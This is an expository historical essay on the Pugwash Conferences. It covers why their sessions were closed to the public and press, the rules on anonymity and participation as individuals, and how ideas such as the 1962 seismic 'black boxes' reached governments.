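# Private Sessions and Public Statements at the Pugwash Conferences

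## What Pugwash was and why its meetings were closed

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, or Pugwash for short, are international meetings where scientists and other specialists discuss nuclear weapons and other dangers that science has helped create. The name comes from a fishing village in Nova Scotia, Canada, where twenty-two scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in July 1957. Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, the Polish-born British physicist who had managed it from 1957 until 1973.

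Participants do most of their work in closed sessions, which exclude the public and press. Nobody may name or quote the speakers outside these sessions. Pugwash also addresses the public, mostly through statements (also called communiqués) issued after a meeting, and occasionally through a declaration, a long statement that sets out a programme. Within six months of the first conference, the founders had to decide whether meetings should be open or closed, and they disagreed.

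### The Manifesto and the first conference

Pugwash grew out of a public appeal that the British philosopher Bertrand Russell read to a packed hall in London on 9 July 1955. The appeal became known as the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, count nine Nobel laureates among its eleven signatories. The signatories included Albert Einstein and the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, who was the only one from the Eastern bloc.

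The hydrogen bomb prompted the appeal. In March 1954 an American test in the Pacific, Castle Bravo, was far more powerful than its designers expected, and its radioactive fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them. According to Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, this accident broke the secrecy around the weapon, started a dispute over how much harm fallout did, and led to a new wave of opposition among scientists. Russell and his co-signatories warned that the arms race now put the future of the human race in doubt. They asked governments to settle their differences peacefully and scientists to "assemble in conference" and discuss what to do. Newspapers around the world reported the appeal.

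Organising the conference took two years. Russell had prepared the Manifesto with Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and Communist who headed the Communist-led World Federation of Scientific Workers, but for the conference he insisted on political neutrality and on independence from every other organisation, including the federation. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American steel magnate, offered his lodge at Pugwash and paid for the meeting. McMaster University's *The First Pugwash Conference* lists the participants as seven Americans, three Soviet scientists, three Japanese, two Britons, two Canadians and one each from Australia, Austria, China, France and Poland. Russell did not attend but sent a recorded message.

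According to Kraft and colleagues, the participants settled on three aims: to influence governments, to keep a channel of communication open among scientists, and to educate the public. Not all of these aims call for the same kind of meeting. Educating the public requires an audience, but scientists from hostile states may communicate better in private. Scientists could influence governments through quiet contacts with officials or through the pressure of public opinion.

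Leo Szilard, one of the American participants, was a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb and had been proposing a meeting of Soviet and Western scientists since 1945. In *Leo Szilard*, an account he drafted on 15 August 1957, he wrote that he had learned most from the informal discussions, in which a man could listen and then answer "with a frown or a smile" without having to say anything. He found these more revealing than what he called the public sessions, by which he probably meant the sessions of the whole group. He had arrived somewhat worried that the Soviet participants would recite their government's published positions. The Americans would then have had almost no choice but to recite Washington's, and the meeting would no longer have been useful.

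This can happen without either side acting in bad faith. A participant who departs from the official line takes a risk at home, and one who makes concessions while the other side recites its position appears to give something away for nothing. A journalist in the room makes both problems worse. But Szilard's remedy was informal talk in twos and threes between the sessions, and a conference closed to the press can still consist of set speeches to one's own compatriots. His account is a good argument for small, relaxed discussions and a somewhat weaker one for closed meetings, and it rests on his impression of a single meeting.

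The Russell Archives' *BRACERS Notes*, a catalogue of Russell's correspondence, record that right after the conference Szilard sent a memorandum to a list of people and asked whether the University of Chicago or another American university might arrange the kind of meeting he had in mind. He also asked Russell for his opinion. Pugwash (1957) released a public statement on 11 July with a list of the scientists who had adopted it. Szilard's name is not on the list, which has six Americans, one fewer than took part.

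### The committee, the national groups and the kinds of meeting

A small group, the Continuing Committee, led Pugwash from 1957. Its first members were Russell as chairman, Rotblat and the physicist Cecil Powell from Britain, the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch from the United States, and the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn from the Soviet Union. Kraft and Sachse date its creation to December 1957, but Kraft and colleagues date it to the end of the July conference and put its first meeting in December. The July date is the better one because Rotblat wrote to Russell on 12 November about a meeting of the committee set up at Pugwash, according to the summary in the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 117096*.

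The committee grew to nine members in 1958, three from each of the nuclear powers of the time, and added members from other countries from 1962. In the early years it decided almost everything, including where to meet, what to discuss and, above all, whom to invite. Its functions later passed to a larger Council and the Council's Executive Committee.

That last power mattered because Pugwash had no members. Kraft and Sachse explain that anyone who had attended a conference could call himself a Pugwashite, but an invitation one year did not guarantee another. Names reached the committee largely by word of mouth. In 1958 the committee called for national groups, which could maintain contacts with scientists and officials in their own countries between conferences. There were ten of these groups by 1962 and more than thirty by 1972. According to British Pugwash (2025), the British one began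 as an advisory committee at the first conference and became the British Pugwash Group in 1963. National groups came to nominate the participants, but Rotblat warned in a paper in the newsletter of Pugwash (1981) that some groups might consist of a single person, and that the Council should then choose participants itself.

The conference is the main event, held every year from 1959. It typically lasts three to five days, and participants discuss papers they have circulated beforehand. Attendance grew quickly, from the original 22 people to 175 in London in 1962 and 223 in Munich in 1977. People who attended both the small ninth conference and the large tenth in 1962 agreed that the ninth had been pleasanter and much more useful, according to Physics Today's *Pugwash 1962*. The tenth conference adopted a policy of small specialised meetings for the next four or five years.

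Since 1961, Pugwash conferences have regularly split into working groups, each of which discusses one subject and writes a report on what it discussed and agreed. Symposia, which date from the 1960s, are separate, smaller meetings on one theme, and their papers have often come out as books. Workshops are smaller still, or at least more expert, and are often held in series. The fourth workshop on nuclear forces in Europe, for example, brought twenty-four people from thirteen countries to Geneva for two days in May 1981.

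Participants in all of these meetings attend as individuals, not as representatives of a government or an institution. Rotblat considered this the main and unique feature of Pugwash, but he conceded that it was only partly true. Some participants came with a brief, and some countries chose people who could be relied on to hold official views. But nobody admitted to having a brief, so nobody could reject a proposal because it conflicted with one. In Rotblat's experience, this was why the two sides sometimes managed to compromise.

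For comparison, Rotblat pointed to a Soviet–American study group, an offshoot of Pugwash whose members stood closer to their governments. It broke up when the Vietnam War became serious, because the governments would not let any talks that seemed even slightly official continue, while Pugwash went on discussing Vietnam. Rotblat was defending the rule against a proposal to abolish it and chose an example that supported his case, but his general point agrees with what Kraft and Sachse found about the committee itself. Its Soviet members belonged to an elite with direct links to the Kremlin, while Rotblat and Rabinowitch were political outsiders in London and Washington. It is hard to see what Rotblat could have represented if each member had formally represented his country.

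### Broker and advocate

Scientists who want to reduce the danger of war can act as honest brokers, who help opposed parties explore their options without pressing for one of them, or as advocates, who argue in public for a particular policy. Russell and his co-signatories were advocates in July 1955, when they called for an end to the arms race and to nuclear tests. A physicist acts as a broker when he learns in conversation what kind of inspection his Soviet colleagues could accept and mentions it to an adviser in Washington.

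A person can take part in private talks and campaign publicly at different times. It is harder for one organization to do both at once, because a government may doubt the neutrality of a group that campaigns against its policy. But a government may also ignore scientists who never speak publicly.

Brokering at Pugwash was a form of Track II diplomacy, the specialist term for unofficial talks between influential people from opposed states. If officials also take part in an unofficial capacity, the term is Track 1.5. Kraft and Sachse describe the conferences in these terms and cite the political scientist Emanuel Adler, who likened Pugwash to a switchboard through which people made and maintained connections. By 1967 Rotblat was also calling it an unofficial channel where people could discuss ideas before governments took them up.

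When the Continuing Committee weighed open meetings against closed ones in December 1957, it had one conference to go by and hoped, without evidence, that governments would listen. Western governments were suspicious of Pugwash and only began to send advisers to the conferences in the early 1960s.

### The decision of December 1957

In *Should Pugwash Go Public?*, another paper in the 1981 newsletter, Rotblat wrote that the committee debated the question at its first meeting. Russell led the argument for open meetings and Szilard the argument for closed ones. The committee considered how best to tackle the most urgent problems of the day, along with the views of eminent scientists in Britain and the United States, whose comments it had invited in a questionnaire. It chose closed meetings, and Russell later came round to Szilard's opinion.

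This recollection dates from more than twenty-three years later, and it is puzzling because Szilard did not belong to the committee. Letters in the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Notes* suggest an explanation. In late November 1957 Rotblat consulted Russell about a guest whom Szilard and the physicist Victor Weisskopf wanted to bring to London. Russell replied that the guests should come to an informal meeting and that the committee should make the final decisions afterwards. A non-member could therefore lead a debate without having a vote. The surviving minutes of the formal meeting are dated 18 to 20 December. On 23 December Rotblat complained to Russell that the people at the London meetings had been "obsessed by their own ideas" and unwilling to respond to those of others, which sounds like a real quarrel.

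The same letters show that the organisers wanted privacy for the December meeting before anyone had settled the general rule. In a postscript of 27 November, Rotblat pointed Russell to that day's *News Chronicle*, in which Eaton talked about his coming trip to London for a meeting they had hoped to keep the press out of. Russell's preference for openness therefore presumably applied to the conferences and not to the committee's own business.

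There is less evidence about the dispute itself. The catalogue summaries of the letters do not mention who argued for what, and Kraft and colleagues' account of the December meeting reports the breakdown of the United Nations disarmament talks before it and the decision to hold a second conference. Still, the positions Rotblat attributed to the two men are plausible. Szilard's matches what he had written in August. Russell's fits his actions, since he had launched the enterprise by reading a text aloud to an audience and that same autumn published an open letter to Eisenhower and Khrushchev. Rotblat was also present, as a member of the committee, and had no obvious motive to invent a disagreement in which Russell, whom he admired, fared worse.

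The questionnaire is the least certain part of the story. One on this subject does exist, but it is dated March 1959. In the covering letter, Russell (1959) said the committee was writing to many thousands of scientists all over the world. The committee asked them which activities they thought most urgent and promising, and the first two on the list were large open meetings "directed at influencing world opinion" and smaller, possibly private conferences for an exchange of views. Rotblat instead remembered an enquiry among eminent scientists in two countries before the committee decided. There may have been two questionnaires, or he may have merged the 1959 one, or Szilard's circular of 1957, with the December debate.

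Either way, the 1959 letter makes the decision look slightly less final. If the committee was still asking scientists to choose between open and private meetings fifteen months later, it had adopted a working practice in London without settling the question.

Rotblat said only that Russell changed his mind "subsequently", but he gave the reason. Russell came to think that other bodies were better suited to address the public, such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, the British mass movement of which he became president in 1958. He had not given up on public opinion, but he now had another platform and no longer needed Pugwash to provide one. His change of mind does not necessarily mean that he accepted Szilard's view of how people behave in front of an audience.

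In the same paper Rotblat separated two questions that are often confused under the word "public", namely whether Pugwash should become a pressure group that appeals to public opinion and whether outsiders may sit in on its meetings. He answered no to the first because a mass campaign requires an agreed policy, and Pugwash was "basically" a debating society that could not and should not have one. On the second he argued, much as Szilard had, that an audience would encourage speech-making and that reporters invited for publicity would print whatever they found newsworthy, including half-baked ideas, with names attached.

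Pugwash tried a compromise at several conferences, admitting science writers one by one as observers under the usual rules on reporting, but then gave this up. Coverage hardly increased, and some of the writers annoyed participants by talking a great deal. The trial was small and Rotblat is the only source for it, but it suggests that opening the meetings would have brought Pugwash little extra publicity, which was the main reason for opening them.

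### Lac Beauport

The second conference took place at Lac Beauport, Quebec, from 31 March to 11 April 1958. Its theme was the dangers of the present situation and the ways and means of diminishing them. Eaton paid again. Russell signed the invitations, which Rotblat sent him in batches. Their letters show how the committee chose people who could speak for themselves. Russell thought the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant "too official", but Oliphant attended. The committee had less say over the Soviet participants. It waited for Skobeltsyn to supply the names, and after consulting his colleagues he proposed to limit the party to three, including himself.

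Rotblat was pleased. He wrote to Russell that there had been differences with the Soviet scientists but also some agreement, and that they had engaged with the problems much more than at Pugwash. Meeting in private may have helped. Having twelve days, instead of the four or five of the summer before, surely helped too, as did several of the participants now knowing each other.

The committee sent the papers to governments instead of presenting them to a public audience. On 11 April Eaton sent them, with a joint letter signed by the scientists, to President Eisenhower and the prime ministers of India and Canada, and Russell wrote to President Tito of Yugoslavia the same day. Jawaharlal Nehru replied that the work of the conference was of the highest importance. John Diefenbaker of Canada intended to study the documents when he could. Eisenhower's copy went to the State Department, where an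 official replied that his colleagues were reviewing it. These polite replies do not show that anyone acted on the papers.

The conference may also have issued a public statement. Kraft and colleagues write that Pugwash published one after each meeting, and Rotblat said much the same in 1981. However, the correspondence about Lac Beauport mentions only papers, minutes and the letter to heads of government. If there was a public statement, neither Rotblat nor Eaton mentioned it in their reports to Russell.

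Nobody tried to hide that the Lac Beauport meeting had happened. The conference had its own letterhead listing many eminent Canadian sponsors, and Diefenbaker remarked on the worldwide attention such gatherings attracted. Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, reports that participants at one Pugwash conference described the meetings as "private, but not secret", and the phrase suits Lac Beauport well. The committee did not hold strictly to its decision for long. In September 1958 the third conference met in Austria, its participants adopted the Vienna Declaration, and Pugwash followed the closed sessions with a public meeting in Vienna before an audience of about 10,000.

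## What was kept private in a closed session

The audience in Vienna heard the declaration the scientists had adopted, but not the week of argument in Kitzbühel that had produced it. Four rules kept that argument private. Pugwash excluded the public and press from its working sessions and restricted the circulation of its papers and proceedings. Participants took part as individuals and did not attribute remarks to named speakers afterwards. The word "closed" covers all four rules, but each protects something different, and Pugwash could relax one and keep the others.

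### What each rule protected

Closing the sessions to the public and press protected the discussion, because people tend to make speeches when they have an audience. It did not hide who was there. In its July 1981 newsletter, Pugwash printed the names and posts of everyone who attended the Geneva workshop on nuclear forces two months earlier. The participants included Poland's deputy foreign minister, a Norwegian general who commanded allied forces at Bodø, and a man from the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party.

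*The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, Kraft and Sachse's introduction to their edited volume (2020), describes the ban on attribution as an assurance of anonymity beyond the room, which the Continuing Committee thought essential for frank exchanges. Julian Perry Robinson from Britain and Karlheinz Lohs from East Germany followed this rule in their published account of an April 1981 workshop on chemical warfare, which they signed as their personal view. They reported that some participants considered politics no business of Pugwash, while others wanted "private and noncommittal discussion" of possible diplomatic moves and suggested zones free of chemical weapons, regional agreements and a halt to the production of the most toxic chemicals. They did not say who held these views, or even which side of the Cold War those participants came from.

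Taking part as individuals protected governments as well as speakers. A participant could suggest a concession that his government had not approved, and his government could watch the reaction without having offered anything. The Executive Committee stated that everyone at the Geneva workshop, including the Polish deputy minister, had attended in a "personal and unofficial" capacity. The other participants presumably kept his position in mind, but his remarks did not commit the Polish government.

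Restricted circulation had a more ordinary purpose. Participants read each other's papers before a conference, and Pugwash later produced volumes of Proceedings. In his 1981 paper *Should Pugwash Go Public?*, Rotblat called the Proceedings and the newsletter "semi-public", because outsiders with a genuine interest could also obtain them. He did not want to put them on the open market in their existing form, because nobody refereed the conference papers and their quality was very uneven. He proposed a yearly selection, perhaps titled *The Annals of Pugwash*, that anyone could buy at cost price. On this account, the rule mainly protected participants whose work was unfinished and the reputation of Pugwash. It was also the easiest rule to give up. By 2003, according to its own history, *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, Pugwash was sending the newsletter to more than 2,000 policymakers,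 participants, journalists and libraries and posting it on the web, while its participants still met in private.

The most sensitive matters may never have appeared in a circulated paper. Kraft and Sachse found that Pugwash's leaders preferred to do business in person or by telephone and were wary of writing down anything delicate. The Continuing Committee's minutes often contain little more than a list of agenda points. Keeping such sparse records protected participants from spies and leaks, but makes it hard for historians to check what privacy achieved.

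### Other kinds of private talks

Kraft and Sachse use the term "Chatham House rules" for the way Pugwash handled attribution. Under the Chatham House Rule, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who else was present. This is less secret than classified talks or official back channels, through which leaders exchange messages hidden from the public and most of their own officials.

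| | Pugwash closed session | Chatham House Rule | Classified talks | Official back channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Invited individuals, no public or press | Anyone the organiser admits, sometimes including journalists | People with security clearance | A few trusted messengers |
| Names of those present | Often public | Confidential | Varies | Usually secret |
| Use of what people said | Free, without names | Free, without names | Only among cleared people | Only by the leaders concerned |
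| Whom the speakers represent | Themselves | The rule does not cover this | Usually their government | A leader or government |
| Likely penalty for a breach | No further invitation | No further invitation | Prosecution | Loss of the channel |

Pugwash was stricter than the Chatham House Rule about who could enter the room and whom they spoke for, but more open about who had been there. Publishing the names meant that anyone who read the list for a small workshop could try to guess who had said what. But it also made it easier for Pugwash to deny that it was a conspiracy, and Rotblat could reply to critics that it was not a secretive society.

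Unlike classified talks, Pugwash sessions did not depend on secret information. Rotblat admitted in 1981 that most participants were "pure academics" who knew less and less about the technical details of nuclear weapons. A participant with a clearance was still bound by his own country's law, so there were presumably things he could not say even in a closed session. The law punishes people who disclose classified information, but Pugwash could only distance itself from people who broke its code.

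Kraft and Sachse also describe Pugwash as an informal back channel. They mention Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev from October 1962 to August 1963. Khrushchev could assume that Cousins had access to the president, but a Soviet physicist who heard a promising idea from an American colleague at Pugwash had to guess whether anyone in Washington supported it. That uncertainty made the idea safe to mention but less useful to a government that wanted to know what the other side would accept.

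### Rotblat's five options

By 1981 some Pugwashites wanted more openness, although Rotblat had not seen a specific proposal. He set out five options:

- (a) all Pugwash meetings are open to the public and the media;
- (b) the annual conferences are open, but symposia and workshops are not;
- (c) only the plenary sessions of the annual conferences are open;
- (d) only some of those plenary sessions are open;
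- (e) no meetings are open.

Each of the first four options had a variant that admitted the media but not the public. Rotblat chose (d), the existing practice, under which the public and media could attend at least one plenary session at each annual conference. He wanted these sessions to have set speeches on a topical subject, followed by discussion from the floor. He also suggested holding an open session whenever a conference released a public statement, and holding public meetings alongside symposia and workshops. He thought Pugwash deserved criticism for using its public occasions poorly, but not for having too few of them.

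In arguing for closed working sessions, he considered the public and reporters separately. He saw no use for members of the public except on ceremonial occasions, such as an opening session. They would presumably have no right to speak, but he doubted that Pugwash could restrain visitors who thought their pet ideas more important than the agenda. This objection is weak, because parliaments and courts routinely seat silent visitors. His worry that an audience would inhibit free debate is more serious, and it applies even if every visitor behaves well.

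His main concern about reporters was that they would print names. He also saw no good way to limit how many attended a meeting. The rules depended on each other. Admitting reporters without restrictions would have ended anonymity, and a participant quoted by name in a newspaper would have found it harder to claim that he was only thinking aloud.

The abandoned trial with science writers relaxed only one of the two rules. It let press into the room but kept the ban on attribution. Rotblat complained about the writers, but not that they had named anyone or that participants had become more guarded, so the trial does not support the idea that a journalist's mere presence stifles discussion. It is also not a fair test of how much publicity open meetings would have brought, because a writer who cannot attribute remarks has much less to sell to an editor.

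In the same newsletter the physicists Rudolf Peierls and Carlo Schaerf proposed a way to tell outsiders more about the discussions without admitting them. A rapporteur would write and sign an account of each working group's discussion, and the group would approve only brief statements of what it had agreed. Where the discussion had clarified a disagreement, people from the opposing sides would help write that part. The rapporteur alone would be responsible for the account, which would not commit anyone else. Readers could then learn how an argument had gone without learning who had made it.

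### Participants with instructions

The rule that participants attend as individuals was the hardest to keep, because nobody could check it. Rotblat defended it in a companion paper, *Should Pugwash Continue as a Group of Individuals?*, where he considered whether delegates from national academies, international scientific unions, peace research institutes, United Nations agencies or even government advisory panels might replace them. He was convinced that any such system would probably destroy Pugwash.

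Rotblat's best argument was that if Pugwash had consisted of delegates from scientific bodies, it would have had to stop meeting during crises, when contact was most urgent. Many American scientific bodies, for example, suspended relations with the Soviet Union after its intervention in Afghanistan. The Federation of American Scientists advocated a boycott of Soviet scientists over the treatment of dissidents, but specifically exempted Pugwash. Rotblat took this as recognition of Pugwash's special status, and an exemption from an organisation that otherwise favoured cutting contacts is good evidence for his view.

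Some participants had instructions, which was a harder problem. Rotblat's ingenious reply was that a brief nobody can admit to leaves room for compromise. A participant who cannot cite his orders has to give reasons, which others can answer. Soviet archives now show what some of the briefs contained. In a chapter of the volume edited by Kraft and Sachse, the historian Fabian Lüscher describes the directives that the Soviet delegation received for Lac Beauport in 1958. The twelve pages covered almost every eventuality. The delegates were to mobilise scientists against nuclear weapons and tests, remind the conference of the new Soviet satellites, and maintain that peaceful uses of atomic energy posed no danger to health. Soviet scientists routinely received directives for conferences abroad.

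Yet Rotblat had been pleased with Lac Beauport because the Soviet scientists engaged with the problems much more than before. Their detailed instructions evidently did not rule out real discussion, which supports his position. The next two conferences support it less. The Soviet delegates had instructions to condemn American and British operations in the Middle East at Kitzbühel. At Baden, in 1959, they had to insist on a complete end to nuclear tests and rebut Western objections about inspection. Rotblat remembered the Baden discussions as very heated.

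Keeping a brief secret also has a disadvantage that Rotblat did not discuss. An official negotiator who openly has instructions can ask his government to change them. If a participant pretends to have none, his colleagues cannot tell whether he is giving a personal opinion, which they might change by argument, or a position that only Moscow can change. At Kitzbühel the pretence was unconvincing anyway. Aleksandr Topchiev, the chemist who led the Soviet delegation, read out a telegram of welcome from Khrushchev, and some Western scientists took it as proof that the Soviet scientists merely repeated their government's position. Topchiev reported that his delegation had persuaded them that it showed Soviet scientists influenced the government. He was writing for his superiors, so his claim deserves some caution.

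The rule also meant different things in East and West. According to Kraft and Sachse, communist governments chose participants for their political reliability and briefed and debriefed them. Western participants were freer to criticise their governments, but many had trouble getting those governments to listen. Americans often did speak as individuals, but saying that a Soviet scientist did so was closer to a courtesy that everyone observed.

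### Reports to governments

The Soviet state had a presence at the meetings from the beginning. Vladimir Pavlichenko attended the 1957 conference as Topchiev's translator and aide, and according to Lüscher he also monitored it for the KGB, the Soviet security service. The published list for the 1981 Geneva workshop includes him, with the Academy of Sciences as his affiliation. A month after the first conference, Topchiev sent the Academy's governing presidium a full report that mentioned fierce disagreements between the Americans and the Soviet scientists.

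Topchiev's later reports did not always respect anonymity. When he passed a paper by Szilard to the party's Central Committee in October 1959, he explained that Szilard had repeatedly argued at Pugwash meetings for a balance of terror, in which each side deters the other by threatening its cities. He advised against publishing the paper in the Soviet press because he thought the editors would have to criticise it sharply, which would harm relations with a Pugwash participant. After the Moscow conference of 1960, the Soviet delegation reported that the American biochemist Paul Doty had repeatedly provoked disputes.

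Americans also reported home, though there is less evidence that anyone required them to. Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer on President Eisenhower's science advisory committee, attended Lac Beauport. Paul Rubinson, in another chapter of the volume edited by Kraft and Sachse, writes that Wiesner told the committee and the president as soon as he returned that a ban on nuclear tests would not endanger American security. This was advice, not a record of who had said what. After the Moscow conference, Wiesner went further and reported to the State Department on Soviet willingness to work with Kennedy towards a test ban.

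Information also travelled from governments into the sessions. Several members of the chemical warfare group advised their countries' delegations at the Committee on Disarmament, the official negotiating body in Geneva. Other advisers joined them for the April 1981 workshop, which was by then effectively a Track 1.5 meeting. Perry Robinson and Lohs reported in the Pugwash newsletter that the participants therefore knew exactly how far the official talks had got.

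Pugwash wanted governments to hear what its participants had discussed, so none of this was a failure of the system. *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* explains that insights from Pugwash meetings reach policymakers quickly because many participants advise governments or have held high office. An American at a closed session had good reason to assume that the Soviet government might learn what he had said and that it came from him, which was an advantage if he wanted to influence Soviet policy.

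The privacy that remained was mostly from the public. It kept a Western participant's tentative remarks out of his local newspaper and let governments consider an idea without publicly accepting or rejecting it. Soviet participants had less privacy, because they could not count on keeping what they said in a session from their own government. They could probably speak most privately in the small side rooms and on the walks that the organisers provided, but even there they needed a common language or a translator they trusted. Rabinowitch, who was born in Russia and often interpreted at the conferences, could talk to them without Pavlichenko's help.

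The public sometimes got a more flattering account of a conference than governments did. The official statement from the 1960 Moscow conference described the discussions as "cordial and constructive", while the Soviet delegation reported arguments and accusations from the start. Lüscher points out that Soviet participants had to show their leaders that they had defended the party line, so they had a motive to make the meeting sound more hostile than it was. The people who wrote the public statement had the opposite motive. Because the session was closed, no independent observer could say which account was more accurate.

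## Whether privacy made frank brokering possible

Pugwash's leaders hoped that in closed sessions, scientists from opposed states would talk frankly, find positions both sides could accept and take them home to people in power. They considered this more valuable than letting outsiders check what happened. According to *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, the meetings had "a combination of candor, continuity, and flexibility seldom attained" in official talks.

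### The argument from candour

This argument has four premises:

1. People posture in front of an audience.
2. Without an audience, they explore new positions and make concessions.
3. What they explore reaches people who make decisions.
4. Official channels could not have done the same.

The argument that privacy made frank brokering possible fails if any of its premises is false. Frank talks among scientists change nothing unless a government hears about them. And if diplomats could have had the same conversation, Pugwash was unnecessary.

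Political scientists have good reasons to believe that audiences make people posture. In *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004), David Stasavage modelled a representative bargaining for constituents who cannot be sure that he shares their interests. If they can watch him, he has a reason to take a hard line to prove his loyalty, even when he thinks a compromise would serve them better, so the talks are more likely to break down. If they see only the result, he has less reason to posture, but they find it harder to tell whether he has betrayed their interests.

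In *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (2000), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster compared the convention that wrote the American constitution behind closed doors in 1787 with the French assembly of 1789–91, which debated in front of noisy public galleries. The Americans could change their minds without embarrassment, and James Madison said decades later that they would never have agreed on a constitution in public. But Elster thought publicity had a benefit too. In private, a speaker can simply make threats and offers. With an audience, he has to justify his position by the common good, even if he cares only about his own interests, and this hypocrisy limits what he can ask for.

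Neither theory fits Pugwash perfectly, because both are about representatives who can make binding deals. Pugwash participants had nothing to trade, which weakens Elster's worry about private bargaining, since they had little choice but to argue. It also weakens the case for meeting in private, because people without constituents have less reason to posture.

In Stasavage's model, privacy works because the people whom the speaker wants to impress cannot see him. A more serious problem with applying this to Pugwash is that a Soviet delegate most needed to impress the Communist Party, which received reports on the sessions anyway. Americans could feel watched too. Bernard Feld, a physicist who chaired the American Pugwash group, wrote to Rabinowitch that he had taken a more "establishment" attitude than usual at the 1965 conference in Venice, and had felt that it was "regarded in some sense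 as a test by many people in Washington" (quoted in the volume edited by Kraft and Sachse).

In their introduction, Kraft and Sachse describe Pugwash as both a bridge and a battleground, and call posturing along national and bloc lines a constant feature of the meetings, especially during crises. Participants might have postured even more in public, so the posturing does not show that privacy was useless. Pugwash never held an open working conference that would allow a comparison.

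There is better evidence that people who met in private explored new positions. In March 1963 Gerd Burkhardt, a West German physicist, briefly met Max Steenbeck, an East German one, in Geneva. They began to correspond, and later that year they presented a joint paper at the Dubrovnik conference. West Germany did not recognise the East German state, so officials from the two governments could hardly have written a paper together. In her chapter of the Kraft and Sachse volume, Alison Kraft credits Pugwash with making this goodwill possible. She leaves open how far the German participants influenced anyone in Bonn or East Berlin.

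### Getting ideas to governments

Emanuel Adler compared Pugwash to a switchboard in a 1992 article on how the idea of nuclear arms control spread from American experts to policymakers in both superpowers. The comparison is mostly about how ideas got from participants to governments. Kraft and Sachse think it captures that Pugwash was both a channel of communication and a broker between adversaries and between allies. But a switchboard is useful because it connects people who would otherwise not speak to each other, whether or not anyone is listening in. Adler's comparison therefore supports the claim that Pugwash built a valuable network more than the claim that privacy made people candid.

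Pugwash's connection to Washington was unreliable. In March 1960 Rabinowitch tried to convince President Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, that the conferences were valuable, but Kistiakowsky replied that he was "not at all sure." When Kennedy took office in 1961, he made Wiesner his science adviser, which gave Pugwash a regular participant in the White House. It lost this advantage under Lyndon Johnson. In September 1964 Wiesner and Paul Doty asked for a presidential greeting to a conference, of the kind Kennedy had sent, and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, refused. Rubinson, who describes these changes in the Kraft and Sachse volume, regards the period around the 1963 test ban treaty as the high point of Pugwash's influence in the United States.

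The working sessions were just as private under Eisenhower and Johnson as under Kennedy. Privacy therefore cannot explain why American officials listened in 1962 and lost interest in 1964. At most, it was one of several conditions for frank brokering, and the president's attitude mattered more.

Soviet participants could reach their leaders more easily than Americans could, but had less freedom to criticise them. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength". An American who persuaded a senior Soviet academician might therefore have achieved more than a Russian who persuaded a Harvard professor. But the official standing that made the academician worth persuading also gave him more to lose if he departed from the government's line.

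### What official talks could do

Scientists could also cooperate across the blocs while working for their governments, so the claim that official channels could not have done the same is too strong as a general rule. In the summer of 1958, governments from both blocs sent scientists to a Conference of Experts in Geneva to study how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. The National Security Archive notes that the two sides disagreed about how well anyone could tell underground explosions from earthquakes, but that they produced results despite Cold War rifts.

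When official experts returned to test-ban monitoring in 1959, they disputed data, theories and instruments, and interpreted the evidence along national lines. The Americans stressed the limits of any monitoring system. Shared training in physics did not prevent this split, which counts against the common claim that scientists speak a language that rises above politics. Official talks then continued without producing a treaty. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that the Soviet Union walked out of the three-power talks in January 1962 after 353 meetings.

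The German physicist Klaus Gottstein makes a more modest version of the claim in *Scientific Culture and Its Role in International Negotiations*. He writes that diplomats concentrate on representing their government's position and ask for instructions, while scientists have learned to judge a case on its merits and form their own opinions, so they can suggest something that is in nobody's instructions. Gottstein saw both approaches while he was a science attaché at the West German embassy in Washington. In the early 1970s, the Americans were worried by West Germany's decision to buy some enriched uranium from the Soviet Union, and he helped reassure them with facts and analysis that the decision was purely commercial.

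Gottstein was working as an official, however, so his example suggests that governments can get some of the benefits of scientific discussion by employing scientists. But a proposal made at an unofficial meeting does not commit any government, an advantage that governments cannot easily reproduce. That advantage was important in the case Pugwash's supporters cite most often.

### The black boxes, 1962

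By 1962 the main obstacle to a complete ban on nuclear tests was the difficulty of checking for underground ones. Seismographs could record them, but experts often could not tell a small explosion from an earthquake, so the West wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious events. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States had suggested twenty. In November 1961, according to Time, Moscow withdrew its offer to allow any inspections and said the West only wanted to send spies.

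Ten months later, at the tenth Pugwash conference in London, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed a technical way round the problem. Governments would place sealed, unmanned seismic stations, soon known as "black boxes", in earthquake zones, including some on Soviet territory. The Federation of American Scientists explained in its newsletter that the equipment and data collection would be under some form of outside control. Better records from close to an event would make earthquakes easier to identify, so there would be less reason to send inspectors to investigate unexplained events.

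The six scientists worked out the idea in private, but before the end of the year a Labour member of parliament, Christopher Mayhew, asked the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, about it in the House of Commons. Macmillan replied that the West was "only too anxious" to use the boxes if they could help bring about an agreement. He added that, on the advice he had received, they had a number of limitations and would not remove the need for verification.

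Khrushchev adopted the idea in a letter to Kennedy on 19 December 1962, offering three automatic stations on Soviet territory and two or three inspections a year. He believed that Arthur Dean, an American negotiator, had told a Soviet deputy foreign minister in October that two to four inspections would be enough. Kennedy replied that Dean had said eight to ten. That conversation was between officials and was not part of Pugwash, but the misunderstanding shows a risk of all private talks. Each side can remember an offer differently, and there may be no agreed record to settle the matter.

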